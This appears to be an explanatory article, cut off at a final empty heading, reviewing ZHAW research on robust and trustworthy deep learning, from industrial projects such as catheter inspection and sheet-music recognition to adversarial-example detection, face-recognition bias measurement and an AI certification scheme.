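# ZHAW research on robust and trustworthy deep learning in practice

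## What the industrial projects showed about making deep learning work

Thilo Stadelmann is a professor of artificial intelligence at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) in Winterthur, Switzerland. He and his colleagues study how to make deep learning work reliably outside the laboratory. According to his ZHAW profile, *Prof. Thilo Stadelmann, Dr. rer. nat*, he co-founded the university's Datalab in 2013, has directed its Centre for Artificial Intelligence since April 2021, and was on the team of certAInty, a project on certifying AI systems. *Deep Learning in the Wild* (Stadelmann, Amirian and colleagues, 2018), the group's main account of its industrial work, describes six projects with companies. It predates the Centre and was written at the ZHAW Datalab and School of Engineering.

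Deep learning is machine learning using neural networks with many layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in the training data. Developers then check the trained network on test data not used in training. For images, the group mostly uses convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters across the image.

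Good test results can mislead under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. They can also mislead under class imbalance, when some categories are far more common than others, because a network can score well while failing on the rare ones. Robustness means maintaining performance when noise, bad weather or deliberate manipulation disturbs the input. Uncertainty estimation means measuring how trustworthy an individual output is.

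### Face matching and newspaper pages

The face-matching product compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The developers also had to build models that turn the photographed document the right way up, check whether the image is good enough for a reliable match, recognise what the user is doing at each step, and detect attempts to pass with a photo, video or mask (spoofing).

Spoofing detection was the hardest part. A photograph of a photograph loses quality, so poor image quality is a warning sign. It is an unreliable one, because a genuine user with an old webcam also sends a grainy picture, and an attacker who holds a high-resolution display in front of a 4K camera sends a sharp one. The public datasets for this task proved too easy because they covered few devices, locations and lighting conditions, and the image quality hardly varied.

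The team therefore gave up on a single detector and combined three predictions. The first comes from a pair of CNNs, one for low and one for high resolution, that examine small tiles of the image. The second comes from a classifier that uses more than 20 measures of image quality. The third comes from a recurrent network, which processes video frames in sequence and separates the tiny movements of a live face from the plain shifts and rotations of a picture held up to the camera. A decision tree turns the three probabilities into a verdict. Stadelmann and colleagues report that the combination was much more accurate than any known method alone, but they give no figures.

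In the newspaper project, a media-monitoring service had to split tens of thousands of pages into articles every day. *Beyond ImageNet* (Stadelmann, Tolkachev and colleagues, 2019), a book chapter on deep learning in industry, compares two networks for this task. One classified each pixel as article or border from a small window around it. The other, a fully convolutional network, outlined all the articles on a page in one pass. Its error rate, which combines wrongly assigned, missed and falsely added parts of articles, was 0.1378, compared with 0.2976 for the pixel classifier. The chapter attributes the improvement to the architecture, but the fully convolutional network also had around 6,000 training pages and the pixel classifier only 507, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the architecture and how much from the data.

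Once the system was in production, the developers needed a separate, simpler classifier to filter out pages of classified advertisements, television listings and share prices, which do not divide into articles. They also found by experiment that one model per publisher worked better than a common one, because a publisher often reuses its layout across several titles. Staff at the service were already cutting pages by hand, so the team began to use their corrections as training data.

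### The balloon catheters

Balloon catheters go inside the body, so inspectors check their thin, transparent, reflecting plastic surface for scratches, inclusions and bubbles. The work is slow and tiring, and even experts sometimes need a microscope. About half of the two-year inspection project went into finding and verifying the optical set-up, even though sorting images into good and defective looks like a standard job for a CNN. Under the wrong conditions, reflections and artefacts made the defects hard to see.

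Labelling the images consistently was also difficult. The camera takes a series of shots while the balloon rotates. A person who spots a scratch in the first shot can follow it through the rest and may see no reason to mark it again. But a CNN processes each image separately, so every unmarked shot of that scratch would enter the training data as an example of a flawless surface. Operators needed training to label consistently, and Stadelmann and colleagues found that labels improved when everyone involved had a basic understanding of the method.

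Data augmentation creates extra training images by altering existing ones, often by rotating them. Rotation is harmless for many kinds of image, but not for images of catheters. A scratch along a catheter's axis is more serious than a radial one because it can tear the balloon, part of which may then stay in the patient's body and cause death. Rotating an image by 90 degrees turns one kind of scratch into the other, so a network trained on rotated images would learn to ignore the difference. Its developers could learn of this danger only from people who knew the product.

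According to the slides for their 2018 talk, Stadelmann and colleagues also could not shrink the images to a standard format, because the size of a defect largely decides whether a catheter passes. They instead cut a window of fixed size around each defect. The slides describe the project as work in progress with preliminary results and give no accuracy figure for a finished inspection system. To illustrate which parts of an image drive a network's decision, the group used public X-ray images instead of catheter images. It also used such visualizations to detect manipulated images.

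### Sheet music, a game and automated model choice

Optical music recognition converts an image of sheet music into a machine-readable score. No comprehensive labelled dataset existed, so the team spent a year generating one, called DeepScores, by rendering digital scores and recording the name and position of every symbol. Black note heads make up more than 55% of its symbols, the ten most common classes make up more than 85%, and one class occurs only once.

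Rare symbols often matter a great deal in the pieces that contain them. The usual remedy for imbalance is to give errors on rare classes more weight in the loss, but here the weights would have been so extreme that training became numerically unstable. Most batches of training pages also contained no example of a given rare symbol. The team responded with synthetic examples:

- For rare symbols with at least 300 occurrences, they cut out patches including the surrounding notation.
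- For rarer ones, they took a similar but more common symbol and put the rare one in its place, so that the page still made musical sense.
- Where no similar symbol existed, they generated music that contained the rare one.

Each training page then carried 12 such patches in its top margin, enough for every class to appear within ten training steps on average. The authors called the improvement preliminary and warned that the network might still memorise the rarest symbols instead of learning their general form.

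Existing object detectors also failed, because they were built for photographs with a few large objects, while a page of music holds hundreds of tiny ones. The group's detector makes three predictions for each pixel: the symbol's class, its bounding box, and an "energy" that indicates how close the pixel is to the centre of an object. Training on all three at once was unstable, so the developers trained each task separately, but the energy predictions got worse while the network learned the other two. They then added a round of training on energy alone and finished with a few thousand steps on the sum of the three losses, each divided by its running average.

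To get real-world pages, the researchers printed several hundred scores on different types of paper, scanned or photographed them, and aligned the images with the originals so that the existing labels still fitted. Stadelmann and colleagues report that mean average precision, a standard detection score, rose from 16% on synthetic data to 73% on a harder real-world set. The gain came from better augmentation, longer training, more tuning and real scans combined.

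The game-playing project used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train an opponent for a business simulation. The program earned points only after long sequences of correct actions, so the developers had to add intermediate rewards. They also had to write rules by hand to reduce the enormous number of possible moves. The work was unfinished when they described it.

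Automated machine learning searches for the algorithm and settings with the lowest average loss over several splits of the data into training and validation sets. This project produced the paper's one systematic comparison, on ten datasets. Auto-sklearn, a research system that uses earlier trials to choose the next, averaged 0.765 on the test data. TPOT, which randomly modifies its best candidates over successive generations, averaged 0.750. A partner company's prototype that searched at random averaged 0.699. These averages mix different measures of quality, and the gap between random search and the research systems varied widely across datasets. Random search scored 0.515 against Auto-sklearn's 0.710 on one dataset, but beat both research systems on another.

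### The six lessons and their evidence

Stadelmann and colleagues drew six lessons from these cases.

| Lesson | Advice | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Allow more time than expected for collecting data; expect imbalance and shift | Time spent on the catheter and music projects |
| Understanding | Examine how the network decides; teach operators the basics of the method | Labelling errors; pictures made from X-ray data |
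| Deployment | Plan for continued learning and for many supporting models | Face matching and newspapers |
| Loss and reward shaping | Build expert knowledge into the training target | Staged music training; intermediate rewards in the game |
| Simple baselines | Start simple and add complexity in small steps | Scores on ten datasets |
| Specialised models | Give sub-problems their own models; combine several where one is not enough | One model per publisher; three spoofing predictions |

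The people who did the work wrote these accounts afterwards, and they chose collaborations they regarded as successful. Without failed projects for comparison, a reader cannot tell whether other teams followed the same advice and still failed. The success was also partly provisional, since the slides label the catheter, game and automated machine learning projects, and the industrial version of the music scanner, as work in progress. The teams tested hardly any of the measures by building the same system with and without them. The paper does document the failures along the way well. These observations, such as unstable training and useless labels, are the more valuable part of the evidence because they need no control group.

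The advice on simple baselines is better supported, because the 2019 chapter compares methods directly. Stadelmann and colleagues trained several methods on vibration data from a machine bearing, using the first 200 of 984 measurements, when the bearing was still undamaged. The classical statistical methods and the neural networks all detected the fault at the same point. The networks' signals were less noisy before then, but the authors concluded that deep learning was "not needed on this specific data set". On microscope images of cells, the CNN did better, classifying 93.4% of 10,590 test cells correctly, against 91.1% for the best conventional method. It was slightly worse on the dominant class but better on all three rarer ones, which overall accuracy partly hides.

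The group kept returning to the lesson on data. Simmler, Sager and colleagues (2021) begin *A Survey of Un-, Weakly-, and Semi-Supervised Learning Methods* by observing that industrial vision systems often perform worse than they did in the laboratory and that few people suspect the labels. In *From Concept to Implementation*, Luley, Deriu and colleagues (2023) proposed a development process for smaller firms, which often have little data and little expertise. Usually, experts in the field hand over a dataset once and engineers then work on the model. In the proposed process, new data or labels from the experts automatically start a round of training and evaluation. The engineers review the errors and send puzzling examples back with questions, and the experts reply with corrected labels, more data or an explanation. This process might well have caught the problem with the catheter labels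 early. But it is a template, and Luley and colleagues did not measure whether teams that use it build better systems.

### Later systems for sheet music and bank tickets

In *Real World Music Object Recognition*, Tuggener, Emberger and colleagues (2024) returned to sheet music with a newer detector, which they tested on 12 hand-labelled scans of stained, folded or tilted pages. Trained only on synthetic pages, the detector had an average precision of 87.6% on clean pages and 36.0% on these real scans.

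To fix this, they overlaid synthetic music on 51 scanned blank pages from old books, keeping the darker pixel at each point, so that the notes appeared on real stains and paper edges. Average precision on the real pages rose to 56.5%. Another 200 rounds of training on whole pages instead of cropped pieces raised it to just over 73%, while performance on clean pages fell to 83.3%. A rival approach trained the detector so that a second network could not use its internal features to tell synthetic pages from real ones. It reached only 48.9% and lost more performance on clean pages.

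This is much better evidence than in the 2018 account. However, the team did not report results for whole-page training without the stains, so it is uncertain how much each contributed. The 12 pages also contain only 61 of the 136 symbol classes, so many of the rare symbols were not tested.

To obtain confidence ratings, the team saved ten versions of the network during training and merged their detections. Discarding detections with confidence below 10% raised precision, the share of detections that are correct, from 87.8% to 97.2% on clean pages, but only from 35.7% to 41.9% on the real pages. The partner company ScorePad nevertheless cut the time to digitise a page, including human correction, from 11 minutes with the 2018 detector to 3.5 minutes, even though the newer figure is for lower-quality scores. Professional musicians need about 40 minutes to do this by hand. The system still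 cannot handle handwritten music, and its performance drops steeply when the staff lines are less than 8 or more than 12 pixels apart.

*From POC to production* (Tuggener, Spalinger and Stadelmann, 2026) describes a text-based system that sends support requests from a bank's business customers to the right team. ("POC" stands for "proof of concept".) The researchers had about 12,000 past tickets in 78 classes. As in the music data, the classes were imbalanced. The largest held more than 1,400 tickets, and about half held fewer than 100.

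The team first tried two transformers, the type of neural network that dominates language processing, and got accuracies of 0.716 and 0.759 after roughly 12 hours of training. A support vector machine, a much older and simpler classifier, reached 0.781 after 17 seconds. It used counts of three- to five-character sequences, weighted by how rare each sequence is across all tickets. A plain text search for "pain", the name of a family of payment messages in banking, identifies payment tickets almost perfectly, whereas the transformer got 88% of them right. Both transformers are small by current standards, and the team did not try a large language model as the classifier, so the result supports starting with a simple baseline but does not settle which method is best.

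They used a large language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to strip greetings and other boilerplate from the tickets. Accuracy fell to 0.752, which suggests that the cleaning removed useful information, much as rotating the catheter images would have done. Giving the classifier both the original and the cleaned version of each ticket raised accuracy to 0.79.

The 2018 advice to combine models worked only with some methods. Averaging the classifiers' probabilities made the results worse, because the weaker models pulled down the best one. Accuracy reached 0.796 when two classifiers built on character counts produced a shortlist and a further model re-ranked it. On a test set of about 2,400 tickets, this combination classified about 36 more tickets correctly than the support vector machine.

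The larger benefit lay in knowing when to hand a ticket to a person. Tuggener and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins Bₘ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all N tickets:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

The combined system scored 0.036, an average gap of 3.6 percentage points, while the support vector machine alone scored 0.34. On about 2,000 tickets from a later six-month period, the combined system's accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.78 and the single classifier's from 0.781 to 0.75.

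Neither comparison includes the transformers. The authors rejected them partly because tests before launch showed overconfidence and sensitivity to drift, but the paper gives no figures from those tests. It therefore shows that the simpler system was stable, but not that the transformers were unstable. The tickets come from a single organisation and are confidential, so others cannot check the results directly. The results are also hard to compare with those of published systems because research on such routing often lacks standard task definitions, metrics and reference data, according to the review *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025).

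## Tests of robustness, explanation and bias

The industrial teams mostly found weaknesses while building a system. In separate studies, the group looked for them deliberately by manipulating images, comparing results across ethnic groups and applying a trained network to scans from another hospital.

### Detecting manipulated images

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. To a person, the altered image looks unchanged. *Trace and detect adversarial attacks on CNNs using feature response maps* (Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann, 2018) proposes a way to detect such images. The work was part of QualitAI, a project on inspecting industrial products.

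Their detector starts from a feature response map, a picture showing which parts of an image most influenced the network's decision. It works in four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the activations of the last convolutional layer.
2. Send these activations backwards to the image by guided backpropagation. The network's pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small region, so the program stores where each of those values was and returns the activation to that spot.
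3. Convert the resulting map to grey and compute the entropy of each patch of 3 × 3 pixels.
4. Average the entropy over all patches and flag the image if the average crosses a threshold.

Entropy measures how varied a patch is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

In a simplified version, p is the share of pixels with a given grey value. If all nine pixels have the same grey value, H is 0. If six have one value and three another, H = −(⅔ log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ log₂ ⅓) ≈ 0.92. If all nine differ, H ≈ 3.17. The paper instead takes p from a two-dimensional histogram of the patch.

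The method relies on the observation that the map is usually concentrated on a small region for a clean image but spreads out for a manipulated one, shifting the average entropy. Amirian and colleagues tested this on VGG19, a 19-layer CNN, using the roughly 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Attack | How it alters the image | Images | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% |
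|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | One step on all pixels, in the direction that raises the loss | 50,014 | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| Gradient | One step that lowers confidence in the right class | 50,014 | 92.2% | 95.4% |
| One pixel | Evolutionary search for a single pixel to change | 50,014 | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| DeepFool | Repeated steps towards the nearest decision boundary | 47,858 | 93.6% | 96.3% |
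| Boundary | Starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original | 4,013 | 93.4% | 96.0% |

These rates are high for such a simple test, which also leaves the network unchanged. But a 1% false alarm rate can still be a burden when attacks are rare. If attackers manipulate one image in 1,000, the detector raises about 11 false alarms for every attack it catches.

All five attacks target only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector could look for a change that fools the network while keeping the entropy on the harmless side of the threshold. The authors did not test this kind of attack, which has worked against many other detectors. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten published detectors by including the detector in the attack's loss function. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks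 to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen newer defences.

Later detectors have also scored well against attacks fixed in advance. The detector in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* also analyses a CNN's feature maps, and it caught 98.7% of manipulated ImageNet pictures in a standard benchmark. The ZHAW researchers did not test one known type of attack, Carlini-Wagner, which Rottmann (2020) describes in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* as among the most difficult to detect. Their detection rates therefore apply to off-the-shelf attacks and are weak evidence of how well their detector would work against a determined opponent.

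In preliminary trials with only two or three classes, such as cats and dogs, the researchers could fool the network only with visible changes to the images. Many industrial tasks have few classes, so they may be harder to attack. The maps also help engineers find mistakes that involve no attack. For one unaltered picture of a submarine, the map showed that the network was relying on an object in the background.

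### Two routes to trust

*Two to Trust* (Amirian, Tuggener and colleagues, 2020) made the detector part of a wider argument about why people distrust neural networks. They may doubt that the developers chose a suitable model, or they may not see why the network produced a particular output. The paper proposes automated machine learning for the first problem and interpretability for the second.

Developers often choose a network's design by trial and error, a process that others can hardly repeat. An automated search covers the options systematically, and anyone can run it again. The group's system used one general architecture for images, video and sound, converting the sound into pictures of its frequencies over time. An earlier version came 8th of 20 in a computer vision contest, and the system itself came 4th of 9 in an audio contest.

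For interpretability, Amirian and colleagues reused the 2018 detection results and added a classifier for medical X-rays. One network is used to look for anomalies in a low-resolution image. The centre of its feature response map determines where to crop the original, and another network processes that crop in high resolution. They call the performance promising but give no figures.

They suggest combining the two routes by letting an automated search tune an architecture that is interpretable from the start. They did not build such a system and acknowledge a tension between automation and trust, especially when the search produces an ensemble of many models. The contest rankings are also weak evidence for trustworthiness, since they reward quick and accurate learning. A search optimises whatever score its developers choose, so if the labels are wrong, it will find a model that fits the wrong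 labels.

### Measuring bias in face recognition

A face recognition network converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart.

Glüge, Amirian and colleagues (2020), in *How (not) to measure bias in face recognition networks*, tested whether a network is more biased when its embeddings of different ethnic groups form more clearly separated clusters. The reasoning was that separate clusters show the network has picked up ethnicity and could treat the groups differently. Other researchers had already used this reasoning to argue that they had removed a bias.

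The team measured the clusters with three standard scores. One of them, the silhouette coefficient, is for each face

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to faces in the same group and b the average distance to faces in the nearest other group. The average over all faces lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 0 means that the groups overlap. The researchers compared the scores with actual recognition rates for three openly available networks on about 40,000 photographs, divided almost equally among four ethnic groups. They counted a face as recognised if its nearest neighbour showed the same person.

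| Length of embedding | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 89.1% | 85.3% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 0.062 |
| 256 | 87.9% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 76.0% | 0.029 |
| 2,048 | 88.0% | 84.7% | 83.1% | 79.6% | 0.050 |

Under this idea, the network with 256 numbers should have been the least biased because it had the weakest clusters, but it had the largest gap, 11.9 percentage points between Caucasian and African faces. The other two scores were wrong in the same way, and the same pattern held for gender and age. These results do not establish that weak clusters mean more bias, because there were only three networks, all from one family, and the one with the smallest gap did not have the clearest clusters.

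Glüge and colleagues suspect that the spread within a group matters more than the distance between groups. Embeddings of Caucasian faces lay further apart, which makes individuals easier to distinguish.

In the follow-up *Bias, awareness and ignorance in deep-learning-based face recognition*, Wehrli, Hertweck and colleagues (2021) distinguished bias from "awareness", two properties that the earlier measure had mixed. They define bias as a difference in accuracy between groups, and awareness as how easily a simple classifier can read ethnicity or gender from the embeddings. Awareness was high. Assigning each embedding to the nearest group average identified ethnicity with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.957 and 0.918 for two networks, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The clustering scores had not shown this because they average over all 128 dimensions, only a few of which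 separate the groups.

The researchers then "blinded" the embeddings. They computed the average position of each group, found the perpendicular directions e₁, e₂, … in which these averages differ, and removed those components from every embedding x:

x′ = x − Σⱼ (x · eⱼ) eⱼ

For four ethnic groups, this removes three directions and makes the group averages coincide. Simple classifiers then did no better than guessing, but the error rates stayed at about 10% for Caucasian faces and 15% for African faces.

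So a developer cannot claim to have reduced bias just because simple classifiers no longer detect ethnicity in the embeddings. It is less clear whether removing ethnicity more thoroughly would help, because a small neural network could still recover it from the blinded embeddings, with scores of 0.855 and 0.913. Wehrli and colleagues instead recommend more balanced training data, which is plausible, but they did not retrain a network to test this.

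They also found that the systems more often failed to match two pictures of the same person when the faces were Caucasian, and more often matched two different people when the faces were African. A single distance threshold produces this pattern when one group's embeddings are more spread out than another's. In police work, wrongly matching two people can make an innocent person a suspect. Separate thresholds for each group could even out the errors, but the system would first have to classify people by ethnicity, which the authors consider questionable.

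Unequal accuracy across demographic groups was still a major research topic when Kotwal and Marcel (2025) surveyed the field in *Review of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition*. The ZHAW results imply that, for certifying fairness, measurements of a network's internal structure cannot replace error rates for each group. A certifier needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates, at the threshold the product will use. Agreeing beforehand on how to compare groups also matters, because accuracies of 90% and 85% sound close, although the second group's error rate is 50% higher.

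Bias tests also need enough data for each combination of characteristics. The test set looked balanced by ethnicity, but only 344 of its 40,319 images were labelled both "African" and "female". The gender labels came from a classifier with a reported accuracy of around 88%.

### Making CT scans more alike

Distribution shift can be severe in medicine because hospitals use different scanners and settings. In *PrepNet*, Amirian, Montoya-Zegarra and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the resulting differences between images before diagnosis, using COVID-19 in two-dimensional CT images as their example.

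PrepNet is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. During training, a second network predicts which dataset each reconstructed scan came from. The autoencoder learns to keep the scan close to the original while making that prediction as hard as possible. The researchers then train a separate classifier on the reconstructed scans to detect COVID-19.

The researchers tested PrepNet on one dataset from São Paulo and one from Wuhan. Without PrepNet, a classifier averaged 85.9% on test scans from the dataset it had trained on, but only 41.6% on scans from the other. With PrepNet, the figures were 84.0% and 53.4%. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the scans reached 48.4% on the other dataset, so more than half of the improvement came without any attempt to hide the scans' origin.

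Even the improved result is little better than guessing, and the measure used makes it look better than it is. The paper's measure is labelled balanced accuracy, which should be the average of sensitivity (the share of infected patients the system identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Several of the reported figures instead match plain accuracy, which gives more weight to the larger group. Averaging the published sensitivities and specificities gives 38.3% before PrepNet and 46.4% after it, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

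The difference is greater on scans from Moscow, which the researchers had kept out of training. The reported score rose from 60.7% to 70.7%, but the average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 70.1% to 65.0%. Sensitivity rose from 52.5% to 75.6%, while specificity fell from 87.7% to 54.4%. Amirian and colleagues argue that missing an infection is worse than a false alarm, which further tests can correct. That may be right for screening, but lowering the original classifier's decision threshold would also reduce missed infections and increase false alarms.

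The researchers found distorted reconstructions and suspect that PrepNet erases some of the information needed for diagnosis. The bank-ticket team had a similar problem when it cleaned its texts. The work on PrepNet shows that a good test score can be a very poor guide to performance at another hospital, but PrepNet is not a usable remedy.

### Building robustness into the architecture

The group has had more success with rotation, which is a simpler kind of shift. Networks are usually trained on rotated copies of images to handle it, but they then have to learn every orientation of an object separately. *Efficient rotation invariance in deep neural networks through artificial mental rotation* (Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber, 2025) describes a method that instead turns the image upright before classifying it. The method's name refers to psychological experiments in which people took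 longer to match two shapes the further one was rotated from the other.

Artificial mental rotation (AMR) adds a small module to a network that has already learned to classify upright images. The module takes features from five points in the network and chooses one of 360 angles. A standard program rotates the image back by that angle, and the original network, which stays unchanged, classifies the result. Training the module needs no manual labels, because the developers rotate upright images themselves and so know the correct angle.

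The researchers masked the corners of all images so that the frame would not reveal the angle of rotation. They tested rotations in two-degree steps and averaged the accuracy over several architectures.

| Dataset | Upright images | Rotated, no remedy | Rotated, trained on rotated copies | Rotated, with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.0% | 50.1% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 86.7% | 16.5% | 61.8% | 79.6% |
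| Oxford Pet | 74.1% | 48.3% | 60.3% | 71.2% |

AMR recovered most of the lost accuracy on all three datasets. The comparison somewhat favours AMR, because its module was trained in addition to the original network, and the networks trained on rotated copies might have improved with longer training. On Stanford Cars, AMR worked less well with some large networks, especially when the cars were almost upright.

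A module trained on digital rotations might learn to recognise traces of the rotation program. To test this, Tuggener and colleagues printed seven images, turned the paper by hand and photographed each at 12 angles. The module raised accuracy on these 84 photographs from 57% to 96%, which is convincing evidence against that explanation, though the sample is small. They also attached the module, without retraining it, to a network that outlines objects. Rotating the images lowered that network's score for overlap with the correct outlines from 57.6 to 32.7, and AMR raised it to 55.2.

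AMR is fairly close to industrial use, because a company could add it to an existing classifier. For the ResNet family of networks, it gave a net benefit on average once more than 7.5% of the images were rotated, compared with 30% for training on rotated copies. However, it requires a second pass through the network for every image.

The method assumes that a picture shows one main object, rotated in the plane of the picture, with a recognisable upright position. On a production line, parts may also tilt out of that plane or lie at different angles in the same picture. Where the direction of a defect matters, as with the catheter scratches, the method must determine upright from the object, not the defect. The researchers have not reported testing it in a factory.

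*The Cooperative Network Architecture* (Sager, Grewe and colleagues, 2024; published in *Neural Computation* in 2026) proposes a more radical change to how a network represents objects. An ordinary CNN represents an object as a fixed pattern of activations. In the Cooperative Network Architecture (CNA), units that respond to neighbouring parts of the image reinforce one another over several time steps, and the group that stays active represents the object.

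Fixed filters convert the image into features that are either on or off. Each unit in the next stage receives support from nearby features and from active units around it. Connections between units that are often active together grow stronger. This rule, known as Hebbian learning, needs no labels. The units supporting each unit form a "net fragment", and overlapping fragments join into a "net" that covers the whole object.

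To remove noise, CNA makes it steadily harder for units to stay on. It scales each unit's support to a value a between 0 and 1 and raises it to a growing power:

a^γ, with γ = 1.2 + 0.2t

where t is the time step. The unit stays on only if the result exceeds a threshold. With constant support, a well-supported unit at 0.9 goes from 0.88 at the start to 0.71 after ten steps, while a weakly supported one at 0.5 goes from 0.44 to 0.11. When a unit switches off, its neighbours lose support as well, so an incoherent group can collapse in a chain reaction.

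On a simple vision task, Sager and colleagues showed that CNA can recombine learned fragments to represent new patterns, complete figures with missing parts and suppress noise. An inspection system needs these abilities when the image is poor. But this first version has only one area of learned units, and they leave recognizing objects from different viewpoints to future systems with several cooperating areas. CNA is therefore still basic research, much further from factory use than AMR.

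## A certification scheme for AI systems

The studies of manipulated images, face recognition and CT scans each used tests designed for one kind of system. A certifier judges systems built by others and needs to know in advance which tests to ask for and which legal requirement each test serves. The certAInty project produced a scheme for this purpose. According to the project record, *certAInty*, ZHAW worked on it with CertX, a certification company in Fribourg, from November 2022 to December 2024 on a budget of CHF 753,657.

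*Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems* (Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of the scheme and applied part of it to an example. *AI Assessment in Practice* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues, 2025) described an extended version and the software that supports it. Stadelmann belonged to the team but did not co-author either of these two main papers.

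### From a legal requirement to a test

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, to be accurate and robust. But laws and technical standards do not make clear which methods and metrics a company should use to show this. The team therefore analysed 38 documents, including EU legislation, international standards and guidance from the European aviation safety agency. They turned the demands in these documents into objectives, which an applicant must achieve or show, and means of compliance (MOCs), which are the processes, documents or technical methods the applicant uses to show that it has met the objectives.

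Under one objective, for instance, the applicant must define metrics for the system's performance and reliability. The objective's three MOCs require the applicant to choose suitable metrics for each main task, state the performance expected on the training, validation and test data, and justify the choice. For a system that finds objects in images, suitable metrics include precision and recall (the share of actual objects that the system finds). A certifier can then assess a legal requirement for accuracy by comparing measured values with a target.

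The scheme does not set the target itself, so the applicant and the certifier must settle the hardest question, which is how well a system has to perform. This is reasonable, because no single figure would suit both a medical classifier and a vehicle detector, but it means that two systems could meet the same objective with very different error rates.

Some MOCs are also much more specific for simple models than for deep networks. The applicant explains a decision tree's output by listing the branches that led to it, and a linear regression's output by naming the inputs with the largest coefficients. A deep network's output cannot be explained this directly, so the applicant must choose an explanation method, justify it and have it evaluated statistically and by people.

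The first version of the scheme covered only transparency (29 objectives and 100 MOCs) and reliability (44 objectives and 156 MOCs). The extended version has more objectives but almost the same number of MOCs.

| Aspect | Objectives | MOCs |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |
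| Total | 139 | 260 |

Almost half of the objectives concern human oversight, but they have only about one MOC each, compared with about three for reliability. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that aspects involving people are hard to automate and lack established technical methods. Safety has only two objectives and six MOCs. The number of objectives is a poor measure of strictness, since a single one could require a full hazard analysis, but so few MOCs are unlikely to replace an existing safety standard for a machine or medical device.

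For human oversight, the scheme first assigns the system to one of four levels:

- **Human control:** the AI only assists, and a person makes every decision.
- **Human-in-the-loop:** the AI acts partly on its own, but a person must intervene or confirm.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the AI acts almost independently, while a person monitors it and occasionally overrides it.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the AI also handles unexpected situations alone, and people only set it up.

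The extended version did not cover fairness or data privacy, and the authors planned to add data governance first. They also expected general-purpose models, such as large language models, to need new objectives and methods, because these models' behaviour depends heavily on context and is sometimes unpredictable. A project poster by Denzel, Forster and colleagues, *certAInty* (2025), lists fairness and data governance among the properties the scheme can assess, but gives no objectives for them. This gap matters because the group's own face recognition studies had shown that a plausible measure of bias can easily mislead.

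### Dividing up the possible inputs

The reliability objectives start from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where an ODD might restrict a car to motorways on clear days. Engineers use the ODD to divide the possible inputs into three regions, each with its own requirement:

| Region | Inputs | What the system should do |
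|---|---|---|
| Regular | Normal conditions with small disturbances | Perform reliably |
| Robustness | Difficult but still expected conditions with large disturbances | Keep working |
| Out-of-domain | Data from outside the stated conditions | Catch the input before it causes an error |

The applicant must also estimate uncertainty and plan what to do when it is high. How much fog moves an image from the regular to the robustness region is a matter of judgement, and the scheme allows different boundaries for different kinds and severities of disturbance. A company that draws its ODD narrowly will find the tests easier to pass, so a certifier has to compare the ODD with how customers will use the product.

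To find tests for the regions, the team identified more than 55 metrics and 95 methods, then chose 35 metrics and 50 methods for trials. They considered relevance, computing requirements, running time and how much information about the system each method needs. The last criterion matters to an outside certifier, who may not have access to a model's weights. It is somewhat unclear what the 95 methods cover, because the 2025 paper gives that number once for reliability alone and once for several aspects of trustworthiness together.

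### Keeping the evidence up to date

The team put the scheme into Jira, a commercial program for tracking tasks. Each objective is a main entry with its MOCs below it, and each entry records the relevant phase of development, the risk level, the references and whether someone has approved it. For a new customer, the certifier copies the whole project, adapts it to the system and works through the MOCs. A certifier with 260 MOCs to check needs a reliable record of who approved what and on which evidence.

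A separate software pipeline runs the technical tests. It stores every version of the code, data and model. When a developer changes the code or the data, the pipeline retrains the model, repeats the tests and saves the results. Many of the tests come from existing open-source collections, such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Developers can use the pipeline while building a system, and certifiers can use it to examine a finished one.

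This way of working is part of machine learning operations (MLOps), the practice of managing models in production with version control, automated tests and monitoring. In *MLOps as Enabler of Trustworthy AI* (2024), Billeter, Denzel and colleagues argue that MLOps makes systems more trustworthy from the start. A later ZHAW paper, *Continuous Assessment Driven Requirements Elicitation For Trustworthy AI Systems* (2025), criticises most assessment frameworks because they are designed for use only after development.

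The argument is convincing as far as records are concerned. Test results apply to one version of a model, so they soon go out of date unless the pipeline repeats the tests automatically. However, the pipeline cannot improve the tests, and it will also repeat unsuitable ones.

### The construction vehicle example

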